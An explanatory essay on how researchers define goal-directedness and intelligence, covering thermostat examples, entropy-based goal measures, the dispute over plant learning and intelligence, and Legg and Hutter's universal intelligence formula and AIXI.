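Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, its chance is 30 per cent.

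An experimenter can change how often the cheese is on each side or how often the mouse slips on the ice. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should choose left. If the cheese is usually on the right but the mouse slips the opposite way 75 per cent of the time, it should also choose left, because that will usually take it right. A mouse that changes its choice in both cases, after enough trials to learn about the change, is choosing according to where its choice leads, while a mouse that always chooses right is not. The mouse needs those trials because no agent can adapt to a change it has no way of knowing about.

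Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room even colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

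The same reasoning excludes many systems far more capable than a thermostat. A program that learned a game by reinforcement learning and whose policy no longer changes generally isn't an agent by this definition, although the training process is. So Kenton and colleagues may not count a frozen policy that plays very well as an agent, even when it clearly is one by Orseau and colleagues' standard. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Their definition also makes more precise the idea that the thermostat's goal belongs to its designers, since they are the ones who would have responded to a different heater.

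### Measuring a thermostat's goal in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a particular goal, instead of asking whether the system is an agent. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is based on prediction, like Dennett's account. It is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

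Suppose a room is cold half the time and warm half the time, and a thermostat can turn the heater on or leave it off. Heating a cold room or leaving a warm room alone makes the room OK, which has a utility of 1. Heating a warm room or leaving a cold room alone has a utility of 0.

The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. The idea is to assume nothing about the system except how well it pursues the goal. In this example, the most random policy takes the right action with the same probability, *p*, whether the room is cold or warm.

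2. Use each of these policies to predict the real thermostat. The score for each prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that the thermostat took. If the thermostat is right a fraction *q* of the time, the average score is *q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* equals *q*.

3. Subtract the score for guessing at random. A random guess gives each action a probability of one half, and log₂ ½ is −1, so subtracting it adds 1.

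The thermostat's goal-directedness is therefore

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*) bits.

If the thermostat is always right, both logarithmic terms are zero and the result is 1 bit. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the terms are about −0.14 and −0.33, which leaves 0.53 bits. If the heater is stuck on, the thermostat is right whenever the room is cold and wrong whenever it is warm, so *q* is one half and the result is 0.

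| Thermostat | How often it is right | Goal-directedness towards "room OK" |
|---|---|---|
| Working perfectly | 100% | 1 bit |
| Slightly unreliable | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Less reliable | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Heater stuck on | 50% | 0 bits |
| Wired backwards | 0% | 1 bit |

MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that goes towards its cheese 80 per cent of the time. They use natural logarithms, so they get 0.19, which is equal to 0.28 bits.

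In the last row of the table, the thermostat wired backwards gets a positive score even though it always does the opposite of what the goal requires. This is because the measure reflects how unlikely the performance would be by chance, and a system is unlikely to get every answer wrong by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

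The stuck thermostat's score of 0 applies only to the goal of keeping the room at an OK temperature. If the goal is to make the room as hot as possible, turning the heater on is always the right action, and the stuck thermostat scores a full bit. When the observer does not know the goal, the method takes the highest score across all the goals under consideration, so a stuck thermostat can look perfectly goal-directed.

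The score also depends on conditions. If the room is cold 90 per cent of the time, the stuck heater is right 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.53 bits for keeping the room OK, though nothing in the thermostat has changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence does not prove that a system has no goal.

Treating the score as evidence explains some of its other features. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent trying to reach a goal on a windy grid beside a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy for reaching it fell, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. Larger problems also allow higher scores. A perfect controller that must choose the one right setting out of eight scores 3 bits, but this does not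 mean that its goal of a comfortable room is three times as strong as a thermostat's.

A system also scores 0 for any goal that its actions cannot affect. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, the thermostat's score for the room's temperature falls to 0. McCarthy considered the same case and still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it this way helps whoever has to fix it. The two claims are compatible, since a thermostat can register the temperature of a room without being able to change it.

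### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

A measure based only on what systems do in normal conditions cannot distinguish two systems that behave identically in those conditions. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives the example of two tic-tac-toe players. One uses minimax, which considers every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up the same move in a table that lists one for every position. The table need not be very large, because each of the nine squares is empty or contains an X or an O, which allows at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements.

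If the table lists the moves minimax would choose, the two players play identical games. Now suppose the rules change so that getting three in a row loses. The minimax player takes the new rules into account and still plays perfectly. The table player keeps making rows of three and loses to any moderately competent opponent.

Shah concludes that we say an agent has a goal in order to predict what it will do in new circumstances. The minimax player seems to be trying to win, because we can work out its moves under the new rules by asking what would win. We could also say that the table player has the goal of following its table. Shah doesn't want to count that as a goal, but admits he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. One commenter suggested that the goal might lie in the process that created the table. Shah agreed that some goal must have guided the choice of those moves from all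 the possible ones, but said it need not be inside the player. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues say about the thermostat and its designers.

Shah's view affects the order in which goals and general intelligence can appear. General intelligence includes competence at tasks that nobody prepared the system for. If a system has a goal only when its behaviour carries over to new circumstances, then having a goal requires a little of that same ability. No system could have goals of this kind before it had any generality.

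Having a goal may require very little generality, however. The minimax player copes with a reversed rule, but it can't play draughts or cook, so it has a goal while being far from generally intelligent. Goals could still come before wide competence, even if they could not come before every kind of generality.

Whether a system counts as having a goal also depends on what kind of new circumstance we have in mind. A thermostat can cope with weather its designers never tested it in, as long as the heater is powerful enough, but it cannot cope if switching on the heater cools the room. Someone who counts new weather as a new circumstance can say that the thermostat generalises and has a goal, while someone who means changes in what its actions do will say that it does neither.

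### Does the observer decide?

Some researchers conclude from choices like this that having a goal is not an objective property of a system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use a definition in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying any of these conditions requires an arbitrary choice.

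If a person is using a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. We can say that a fixed rule adapts, because its output changes with its input, or that it never adapts, because the same input always produces the same output. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. And if an agent receives no reward whatever it does, none of its actions is a mistake, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward.

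Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency. If it does, and if agency depends on the observer's choices as they argue, then whether a system is intelligent also depends on those choices.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, support the point about goals with a mathematical result. They describe a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and by what counts as success there. A description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. They show that every system has a permissible description, though it may be trivial. For instance, if success is certain whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal.

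McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has a description under which its behaviour is the only optimal one exactly when that behaviour involves no randomness. A working thermostat, a stuck thermostat and the tic-tac-toe table all meet this condition, so requiring such a description doesn't exclude trivial cases. They don't regard the abundance of descriptions as a defect, because they want to know what it means for something to behave as if it were an agent. They leave open whether true agency requires more.

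Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MacDermott and colleagues' measure. They imagine the mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets any, so we cannot tell whether it is looking for cheese or wandering at random. They call the definition too permissive, because every behaviour becomes equally directed at the cheese. But every behaviour scores 0, so the measure is too strict here and misses the goal of a mouse that searches every corner for cheese. That mouse has a goal, just as the explorer looking for a city that nobody built does.

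Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is more serious. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An experimenter can test each of these by changing the cheese or delaying the meal, just as putting a lamp beside a thermostat shows that the device regulates the temperature of its own strip and not of the room. But there is always another distinction to test. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system for its goals runs into the same problem, and conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system.

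How well a model fits is still partly a fact about the system. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but two people using the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, once we have chosen our variables, we don't decide whether the thermostat changes its policy when the heater starts to cool.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, takes this more objective approach. It proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. One could apply such a test to a thermostat by turning its dial from 70°F to 65°F. This changes one small part, and the rest of the system then keeps the room near 65°F, which suggests that the dial's setting stores the target. But if someone knocks the dial, nothing in the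 thermostat moves it back, so the thermostat does not stabilise its target.

Turning the dial can also help test what the thermostat wants when its reading is stuck at 67°F and it heats without stopping. If it wants 70°F and falsely believes the room is at 67°F, turning the dial down to 65°F should switch the heater off. If it wants the house as hot as possible, the dial should make no difference. A relativist could reply that, even if the heater goes off, the thermostat might want the house as hot as possible whenever the dial is above 67°F. That goal fits everything the thermostat has done, and the only objection to it is that it is more complicated.

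## Do plants pursue goals, and does that make them intelligent?

A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the window, and bends back if someone turns the pot. A thermostat corrects for disturbances similarly, but nobody designed the seedling, and it will die if it gets too little light for too long. The view that a thermostat's goal really belongs to its builders is therefore harder to extend to plants. Some plant scientists call plants intelligent because of such behaviour, while others think the word misdescribes ordinary physiology.

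### How a stem bends towards the light

A young stem gets longer mainly because the cells below its tip stretch, and the hormone auxin makes them stretch faster. As Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, explains, auxin gathers on the shaded side of a stem when the light comes from one direction. The sequence is as follows:

1. Light from the window falls more strongly on one side of the stem. Proteins in the cells absorb the blue part of it, and more of them become active on the bright side than on the shaded side.
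2. This difference changes the flow of auxin, which otherwise moves down evenly from the tip. More of it now reaches the shaded side.
3. Cells on the shaded side stretch faster, so the stem curves towards the window. A thermostat's metal strip bends for a similar reason, because one side of it lengthens more than the other.
4. As the tip turns to face the window, the light on the two sides evens out. So does the auxin, and the stem grows straight again.

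This is negative feedback, and it closely resembles the thermostat's.

| | House thermostat in winter | Stem of a seedling |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that drives the action | The strip is colder than 70°F | One side receives more light than the other |
| Action | The heater comes on | The shaded side grows faster |
| Strength of the action | Fully on or fully off | Greater when the auxin is more uneven |
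| What ends it | The strip warms up | Both sides receive equal light |
| How to fool it | Put a warm lamp beside the strip | Shine a blue light too dim to feed the plant |

The stem corrects itself by growing, so its corrections last longer than the heat from a furnace. A heated room cools within hours, but a curve in a stem tends to stay once the cells there have matured.

Growth towards light is goal-directed on the broad definition. Unlike the thermostat, the plant also has something at stake. If Bedau is right that goals involve value, the plant meets that condition, because light is valuable to the plant itself.

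But the plant does no better than the thermostat on Kenton and colleagues' test, which is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose an experimenter dims the main light whenever a seedling bends towards a weak blue lamp. Nothing in the auxin mechanism would make the seedling stop bending, just as nothing in a thermostat would make it switch off a heater that had begun to cool the room. Natural selection might eventually produce seedlings that ignored the lamp, so its role is like that of the thermostat's designers.

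### Roots, vines and a robot that followed headlights

In *Plants*, Calvo Garzón and Keijzer argue that plants are "minimally cognitive", partly because they combine many signals instead of giving one fixed response to each. When a root growing downwards meets a stone, it turns and grows sideways, trying every so often to grow down again. Like William James's frog, and unlike his iron filings, the root gets round the obstacle.

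Some climbing plants in the arum family can grow towards darkness, which tends to lead them to a tree trunk, and then climb the trunk. If conditions there get worse, they may leave it for another. Growing away from the light to reach more of it looks like choosing a means to an end.

Calvo Garzón and Keijzer contrast plants with Philidog, a toy robot that followed lights. At an exhibition, it detected a car's headlights through the hall entrance, went towards them and was run over. They say plants are not hard-wired in this way.

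Combining signals makes behaviour more adaptable, but it doesn't require prediction. Philidog would have survived if a second sensor had stopped it at the sound of an engine, even if it couldn't predict what a car would do to it. The root may need only two rules, one for open soil and one for obstacles, and Calvo Garzón and Keijzer compare it to a simple robot that follows walls. The vine may need only to switch from one rule to another when it touches bark. In AI textbook terms, these would be reflex agents whose rules came from evolution.

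### Does *Mimosa* learn to ignore a fall?

A response that a plant acquires during its life would be harder to explain by inherited rules. The best-known candidate is in *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaflets when disturbed. *State dependence, personality, and plants* explains that folding makes the leaves less visible to herbivores and exposes the plant's spines, but also reduces the light the plant receives. A plant would therefore benefit if it stopped folding when a disturbance was harmless.

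In 2014, Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported dropping *Mimosa* plants repeatedly without harming them. According to Rosciglione, the plants folded their leaves less and less, and the change lasted a long time. In an animal, psychologists would call this habituation, a simple form of learning in which the response to a repeated stimulus fades.

Fatigue could also explain why a leaflet stops folding, since it needs a rest before it can fold again. *Learning in Plants* describes an older experiment that tested this. After a leaflet had stopped folding in response to drops of water, it still folded when a finger touched it, so it had not lost the ability to move.

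That isn't quite conclusive, because a finger may press harder than a drop of water. If repeated drops had simply made the leaflet less sensitive to touch in general, it would have behaved the same way. A better test would use a different kind of stimulus, no stronger than the one the plant had stopped responding to.

Fatigue is also a poor explanation for an effect that lasts long after the falls have stopped, though a general and lasting loss of sensitivity remains possible. Rosciglione treats the result as potential evidence of minimal learning, provided that researchers can exclude alternative physiological explanations. Habituation in animals has a physiological explanation too, so researchers need to show that the change is specific to the harmless stimulus, rather than exclude every physiological explanation.

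### The pea and the fan

Associative learning would be a more impressive ability. Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) tried to teach pea seedlings that moving air from a fan meant light. Evolution did not prepare peas for this signal, so a pea that learned it would be coping, in a small way, with something new.

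The experimenters grew each seedling in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe, with a blue light and a small fan at the top. Three times a day for three days, the fan blew for 90 minutes. The light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always in the opposite arm for others. The experimenters kept changing which arm had the light, so a seedling could not do well just by always growing to the same side.

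By the fourth day, the seedlings had almost reached the fork. The experimenters left the lights off and ran the fan for 26 seedlings, placing it so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the last light. Another 19 seedlings had neither fan nor light, and all of them grew into the arm where they had last had light. In the group of 26, 62 per cent of the seedlings trained with fan and light together grew into the arm where the fan predicted light, as did 69 per cent of those trained with fan and light apart.

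Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, pointed out that the fan might simply disrupt a seedling's growth towards the last light, so that it grows into either arm at random. The percentages amount to 17 seedlings out of 26. If all 26 had grown at random, 17 or more would have grown into the arm predicted from the fan's position about 8 per cent of the time. Comparing them with the other 19 shows that the fan changed how the seedlings grew, but the comparison is much weaker evidence that they used the fan as a guide.

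Gagliano and colleagues found in a preliminary test that the fan neither attracted nor repelled seedlings. But both arms had lights, so the test could not show whether a fan disrupts growth towards the place where a single light had been. Their second experiment, with 83 seedlings, is better evidence that the seedlings did not follow the fan by chance. Most of those trained and tested during their "day" again followed it, compared with only 47 and 20 per cent in the groups trained at other times. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that an internal clock limits learning to the hours when it is useful. In the 47 per cent group, however, even seedlings that had no fan on the final day grew at random, so the clock may have affected the response to light rather than the learning.

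Markel repeated the training with more plants and extra controls, and an observer with no other part in the experiment scored the results blind. The fan made no clear difference:

| Training | Plants with the fan on the last day | Plants without it | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm | 61 | 60 | 0.335 |
| Fan and light in opposite arms | 42 | 40 | 0.387 |

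If the fan had no effect, differences at least this large would still turn up in more than a third of such experiments.

But even the seedlings that Markel left undisturbed on the final day had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas all of Gagliano and colleagues' had done so in the first experiment. If a seedling barely follows the light, it is hard to tell whether it has learned to follow something that predicts light. Markel also used a different variety of pea, and excluded about 40 per cent of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. The fans were rated at 10,000 revolutions per minute, against 5,000 in the original, although Markel reports matching the original fan intensity.

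Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that the replication's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, compared the two set-ups and argued that their differences could not explain the failure to replicate. The plants' weak response to light makes the replication a poor refutation, but the original claim still rests on small samples from one team.

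Even if the pea result were replicated, it would show only a very narrow ability. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) argue mainly against plant consciousness, a separate question, but they also describe an experiment that shows how little associative learning requires. Researchers cut a rat's spinal cord off from its brain, then repeatedly gave the leg a mild shock just before giving the tail a shock that dulls its response to heat. Eventually the leg shock alone made the tail slower to flick away from heat. The isolated cord had learned an association, though nobody would call it generally intelligent.

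### Reaching for a support

Umberto Castiello, a psychologist who studies how people and animals grasp objects, has applied the same methods to climbing peas. Their tendrils sweep slowly in loops until they meet something to hold. *Plant Intelligence from a Comparative Psychology Perspective* (Castiello, 2023) describes how his group filmed the plants with time-lapse cameras and tracked the tendrils in three dimensions.

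The plants adjusted how wide they opened their tendrils to the thickness of the support before touching it, much as a hand opens to fit a cup. Their speed followed Fitts's law, under which a movement takes longer when the target is farther away or smaller. They also corrected their course on the way and moved differently when a second plant shared the pot.

If a plant responds to a support before a tendril touches it, some information must have reached the plant another way, possibly through the roots. Castiello's group has itself published evidence that a signal conveying the support's thickness passes from root to shoot. Such a signal could set the tendril's opening and speed directly, without the plant predicting anything. Fitts's law doesn't rule this out, because it describes the timing of a movement, not the mechanism behind it.

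Mallatt and colleagues make a general objection of this kind, though not about Castiello's experiments. They say plants have only been shown to follow trails of stimuli, and contrast this with certain jumping spiders. A spider on top of a tower could see prey on one of two perches. To reach it, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and choose between two winding routes, with no scent to follow. The spiders usually chose the right route two to four times as often as the wrong one. A comparable test for peas would let a plant detect a support and then remove every trace of it before the tendril began to move.

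### Does Trewavas's definition admit too much?

The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas thinks the case for plant intelligence doesn't depend on such experiments. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Trewavas (2026) defends a definition of intelligence that he took from David Stenhouse's work on animals and applied to plants in 2003: "adaptively variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual". Plants behave mostly by growing and developing, so for them this means adaptively variable growth and development. A variation is adaptive if it improves the chance of survival.

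His examples include *Polygonum*, a small flowering plant. In dry soil it grows far more root and much less shoot, and in shade it grows larger, thinner leaves. Both changes happen within one plant's life and help it get what it lacks, so both count as intelligent.

But human skin tans in strong sunlight, and bones thicken under heavy loads. These changes also happen within one life and help the individual survive. Someone could exclude them by saying they are not behaviour. Cvrčková, Žárský and Markoš (2016), in *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior*, note that the definition requires a prior understanding of that term. Trewavas, however, counts all of a plant's responses to a signal as behaviour. If growing a larger leaf in the shade is behaviour, growing a thicker bone seems to be behaviour too.

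Trewavas accepts much of this breadth, writing that "Life itself is intelligent". Calling a plant intelligent then means little more than that it is alive and adjusts to its surroundings. The definition excludes the thermostat only because a thermostat has no survival to improve. It also fits some clear cases of intelligence poorly, because winning at chess rarely helps anyone to survive.

In support, Trewavas cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who now holds that human intelligence is adaptive behaviour and that IQ does not measure it. But the two men use "adaptive" for quite different abilities. Sternberg complains that people with high IQs have failed to deal with problems such as global warming. Dealing with these requires foresight and planning, which a root does not need.

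Under this definition, adaptive goal pursuit in a living thing already counts as intelligence, so it cannot have come before intelligence. It could still have come before general intelligence, because a plant may respond well to drought, shade and dozens of other conditions that its ancestors faced but be unable to handle a new one.

Khattar, Calvo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, use a stricter definition, under which behaviour is intelligent if it is intentional, flexible and beneficial, and helps the organism achieve its goal. They exclude simple one-to-one responses to a stimulus, which would rule out bending towards light if that were all a plant did. However, their definition assumes that the organism has intentions and a goal, which is part of what the critics dispute.

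### Evidence and words

In 2007, Alpi and colleagues criticised "plant neurobiology", the name some researchers had given to the study of signalling in plants. According to Rosciglione, they argued that plants have no neurons, synapses or brains, so terms borrowed from neurobiology cause more confusion than progress. The field's society later dropped "neurobiology" from its name.

In 1880, Charles and Francis Darwin wrote that the root tip acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals" because it directs the movements of the parts next to it (quoted in Pecere 2026, *Plant cognition after Darwin*). They added that plants have no nerves. Mallatt and colleagues object that cells in a growing tip don't stay in place long enough to form a stable network. In maize, growth pushes all the cells out of the supposed command centre about every 4.7 hours. This is a strong objection to a root-brain,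 but not to the view that a plant's intelligence is spread through its whole body.

Taiz and his colleagues also deny that goal-directed behaviour proves much about intelligence. In Ernst Mayr's sense, it means reaching an adaptive endpoint through an evolved program, which ordinary physiology does all the time. Defenders of plant intelligence reply that the critics judge plants by animal standards. Trewavas, in *Plant intelligence dux*, says that we see nature through "animal-tinted glasses" and miss behaviour that happens slowly. Castiello answers "Yes, of course they are" when he considers whether plants are intelligent, and thinks it is a prejudice to require a brain.

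In a review published in September 2026, Rosciglione takes a position between them, denying that plants are intelligent in the strong sense of conscious, representational or deliberative problem-solving, but accepting the word in a limited sense for flexible, adaptive problem-solving. Rosciglione considers an organism minimally cognitive only if it combines several signals according to context, selects flexibly among responses, uses information from beyond the present stimulus, and adjusts as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus-response rule cannot describe.

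These conditions exclude much of what people call plant memory. Some plants flower only after a cold winter, for example, so they must retain some trace of the cold, but Rosciglione says this does not amount to cognition by itself. Roots that forage for nutrients are a candidate if researchers can show that the roots select flexibly among responses. The review therefore presents minimal cognition as a reasonable hypothesis about some plant behaviour, but experiments still have to confirm it.

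Rosciglione attributes the controversy to different concepts rather than conflicting observations. This explanation fits the dispute over wound signals in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists often study. When something damages a leaf, the amino acid glutamate triggers waves of calcium that spread to distant parts of the plant and start their defences. Both sides accept this but disagree about whether to call it cognition. The explanation doesn't fit the dispute over peas, because Gagliano and Markel disagree about what the plants do.

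Khattar and colleagues found some evidence that the two sides disagree about more than the data. They surveyed 150 people who work on or study plants, and 119 completed the questionnaire. Opinions about plant intelligence varied with respondents' personal beliefs, including beliefs about spirituality and traditional knowledge, but not with their expertise or their familiarity with the evidence. Only about a tenth of the scientists invited by email took part, so those with strong views may be over-represented.

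A larger, blinded repeat of the pea experiment, using plants that reliably grow towards the last light, could show whether a pea can learn to associate a fan with light. No such experiment can settle whether bending towards a window is intelligent, because the two sides already agree on how the stem bends.

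## How do Legg and Hutter define intelligence, and how does a thermostat score?

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. This measure combines success at some tasks with failure at others, so it can score a thermostat, which does one thing well and cannot do anything else.

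### From psychologists' definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started with what psychologists had written about human intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described it partly as the ability to adapt to circumstances. W. V. Bingham called it an organism's ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler said it included acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life.

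Legg and Hutter collected ten such definitions and looked for what they had in common. In all of them, an individual deals with its surroundings. The individual can succeed or fail, which implies that it has some objective. It also has to learn or adapt, because it may face situations it could not have anticipated. They combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

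Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions from those that shared their outlook. Even so, few mention goals directly, and the rest imply goals only if adapting or solving problems counts as success at something. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, which mentions neither goals nor an environment. Legg and Hutter reply that this definition merely replaces the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thought.

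Legg and Hutter also discuss a statement signed by 52 experts, which lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. In their view, these abilities help a system achieve goals, and intelligence is the resulting success. Someone who thinks intelligence consists of the abilities themselves could accept the list and still deny that goals are part of the concept.

### Why the goal is a reward

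Legg and Hutter want to measure machines that may not understand language, so they use rewards instead of instructions to convey what a test requires. Experimenters do the same with a rat in a maze, giving it food when it does the right thing and leaving it to work out what they want. As in Sutton and Barto's scheme, the agent always aims to collect reward, but what earns reward differs between environments.

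They illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins a dollar. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads 90 per cent of the time, a player who keeps guessing one head wins only 18 per cent of the rounds, while a player who notices the bias and switches to two heads wins 81 per cent.

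The thermostat is like the player who never switches. Its target of 70°F is built in, and it cannot receive a reward or change its behaviour in response to one. It will do well in an environment that happens to reward a steady 70°F, but however reliably it holds that temperature, it earns nothing for doing so in an environment that rewards something else.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that putting rewards in the environment is artificial. When a person touches something hot, for example, the pain arises inside the person. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. But they would not let the agent control its own reward, because it could then give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

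*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to a much wider class of goals, which need not involve a reward signal. In a framework like this, keeping a room at 70°F could be an agent's own goal. Under the 2007 measure, achieving that goal raises an agent's score only if the environment rewards it.

### Building the formula

The first part of the formula measures how well an agent does in a single environment. For an agent with policy π in environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent collects, averaged over any chance events in the agent or the environment.

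Adding up rewards raises a problem about time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps the first has 900 and the second has 936. Which is better depends on how much we care about early rewards.

Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, so they don't have to choose a single way to weigh early reward against later reward. The cap also keeps V(π, μ) between 0 and 1. Some environments give most of their reward early and others spread it out, so an agent needs both to learn quickly and to plan ahead.

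The "wide range of environments" is the set E of all environments that meet this limit and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The outcomes can still be random. For example, a computer can calculate that each side of a fair coin has a probability of one half, even though it can't predict the toss.

E contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a trillion zeros, so their complexity is low, but a trillion random bits almost certainly need a program about as long as the string itself. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

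The length of a program depends on its language, so the formula needs a reference machine, a universal computer with a fixed programming language. Given this machine, each environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which is how Orseau and colleagues weight explanations. On the kind of machine that Legg and Hutter use, no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1.

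The universal intelligence of an agent is its reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where the sum covers every environment μ in E.

### Why simple environments count for more

The weights are meant to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Legg and Hutter cite a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

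Occam's razor can fail. Imagine that someone points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", and you get the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person will have learned to say yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent person who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward good assumptions on average, even if they sometimes lead to disaster.

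The weights depend on how complex the environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment might produce an intricate stream of observations but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity would give it a very small weight, even though an agent that did nothing would score perfectly.

Two papers criticise this use of simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions over a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

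### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check their formula by applying it to a series of agents that most people would rank in the same order:

1. A random agent ignores everything and picks its actions by chance. It collects reward where the environment is generous, but cannot take advantage of any pattern.
2. A table learner records what reward has followed each action after each observation. It takes the best action so far 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. It scores higher than the random agent because many environments contain patterns that its table can capture.
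3. An agent with a longer memory bases its table on the last two steps. It can do well in an environment that rewards it for alternating between "up" and "down", which the simple table learner cannot do because it does not take its previous action into account.
4. An agent that looks ahead chooses its action by adding up the next two rewards it expects. This helps in an environment like a playground slide, where climbing earns nothing but sliding down earns more than resting at the bottom. In the first two steps, resting twice earns 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4.

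The best possible agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every possible environment, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, works through all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher on the same reference machine, because AIXI weights environments in the same way as the formula.

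AIXI is still the standard ideal in this field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI uses models of its environment to choose actions, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent that predicts only how much reward each action will bring. In the long run this agent does nearly as well as possible, so even an agent close to the top of the scale does not need an explicit world model.

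The ranking of the simpler agents is plausible but unproven. The agent with a longer memory can learn every pattern that the simple table learner can, but it may learn some of them more slowly because it has more situations to learn about. It could do worse than the table learner in an environment that gives most of its reward early.

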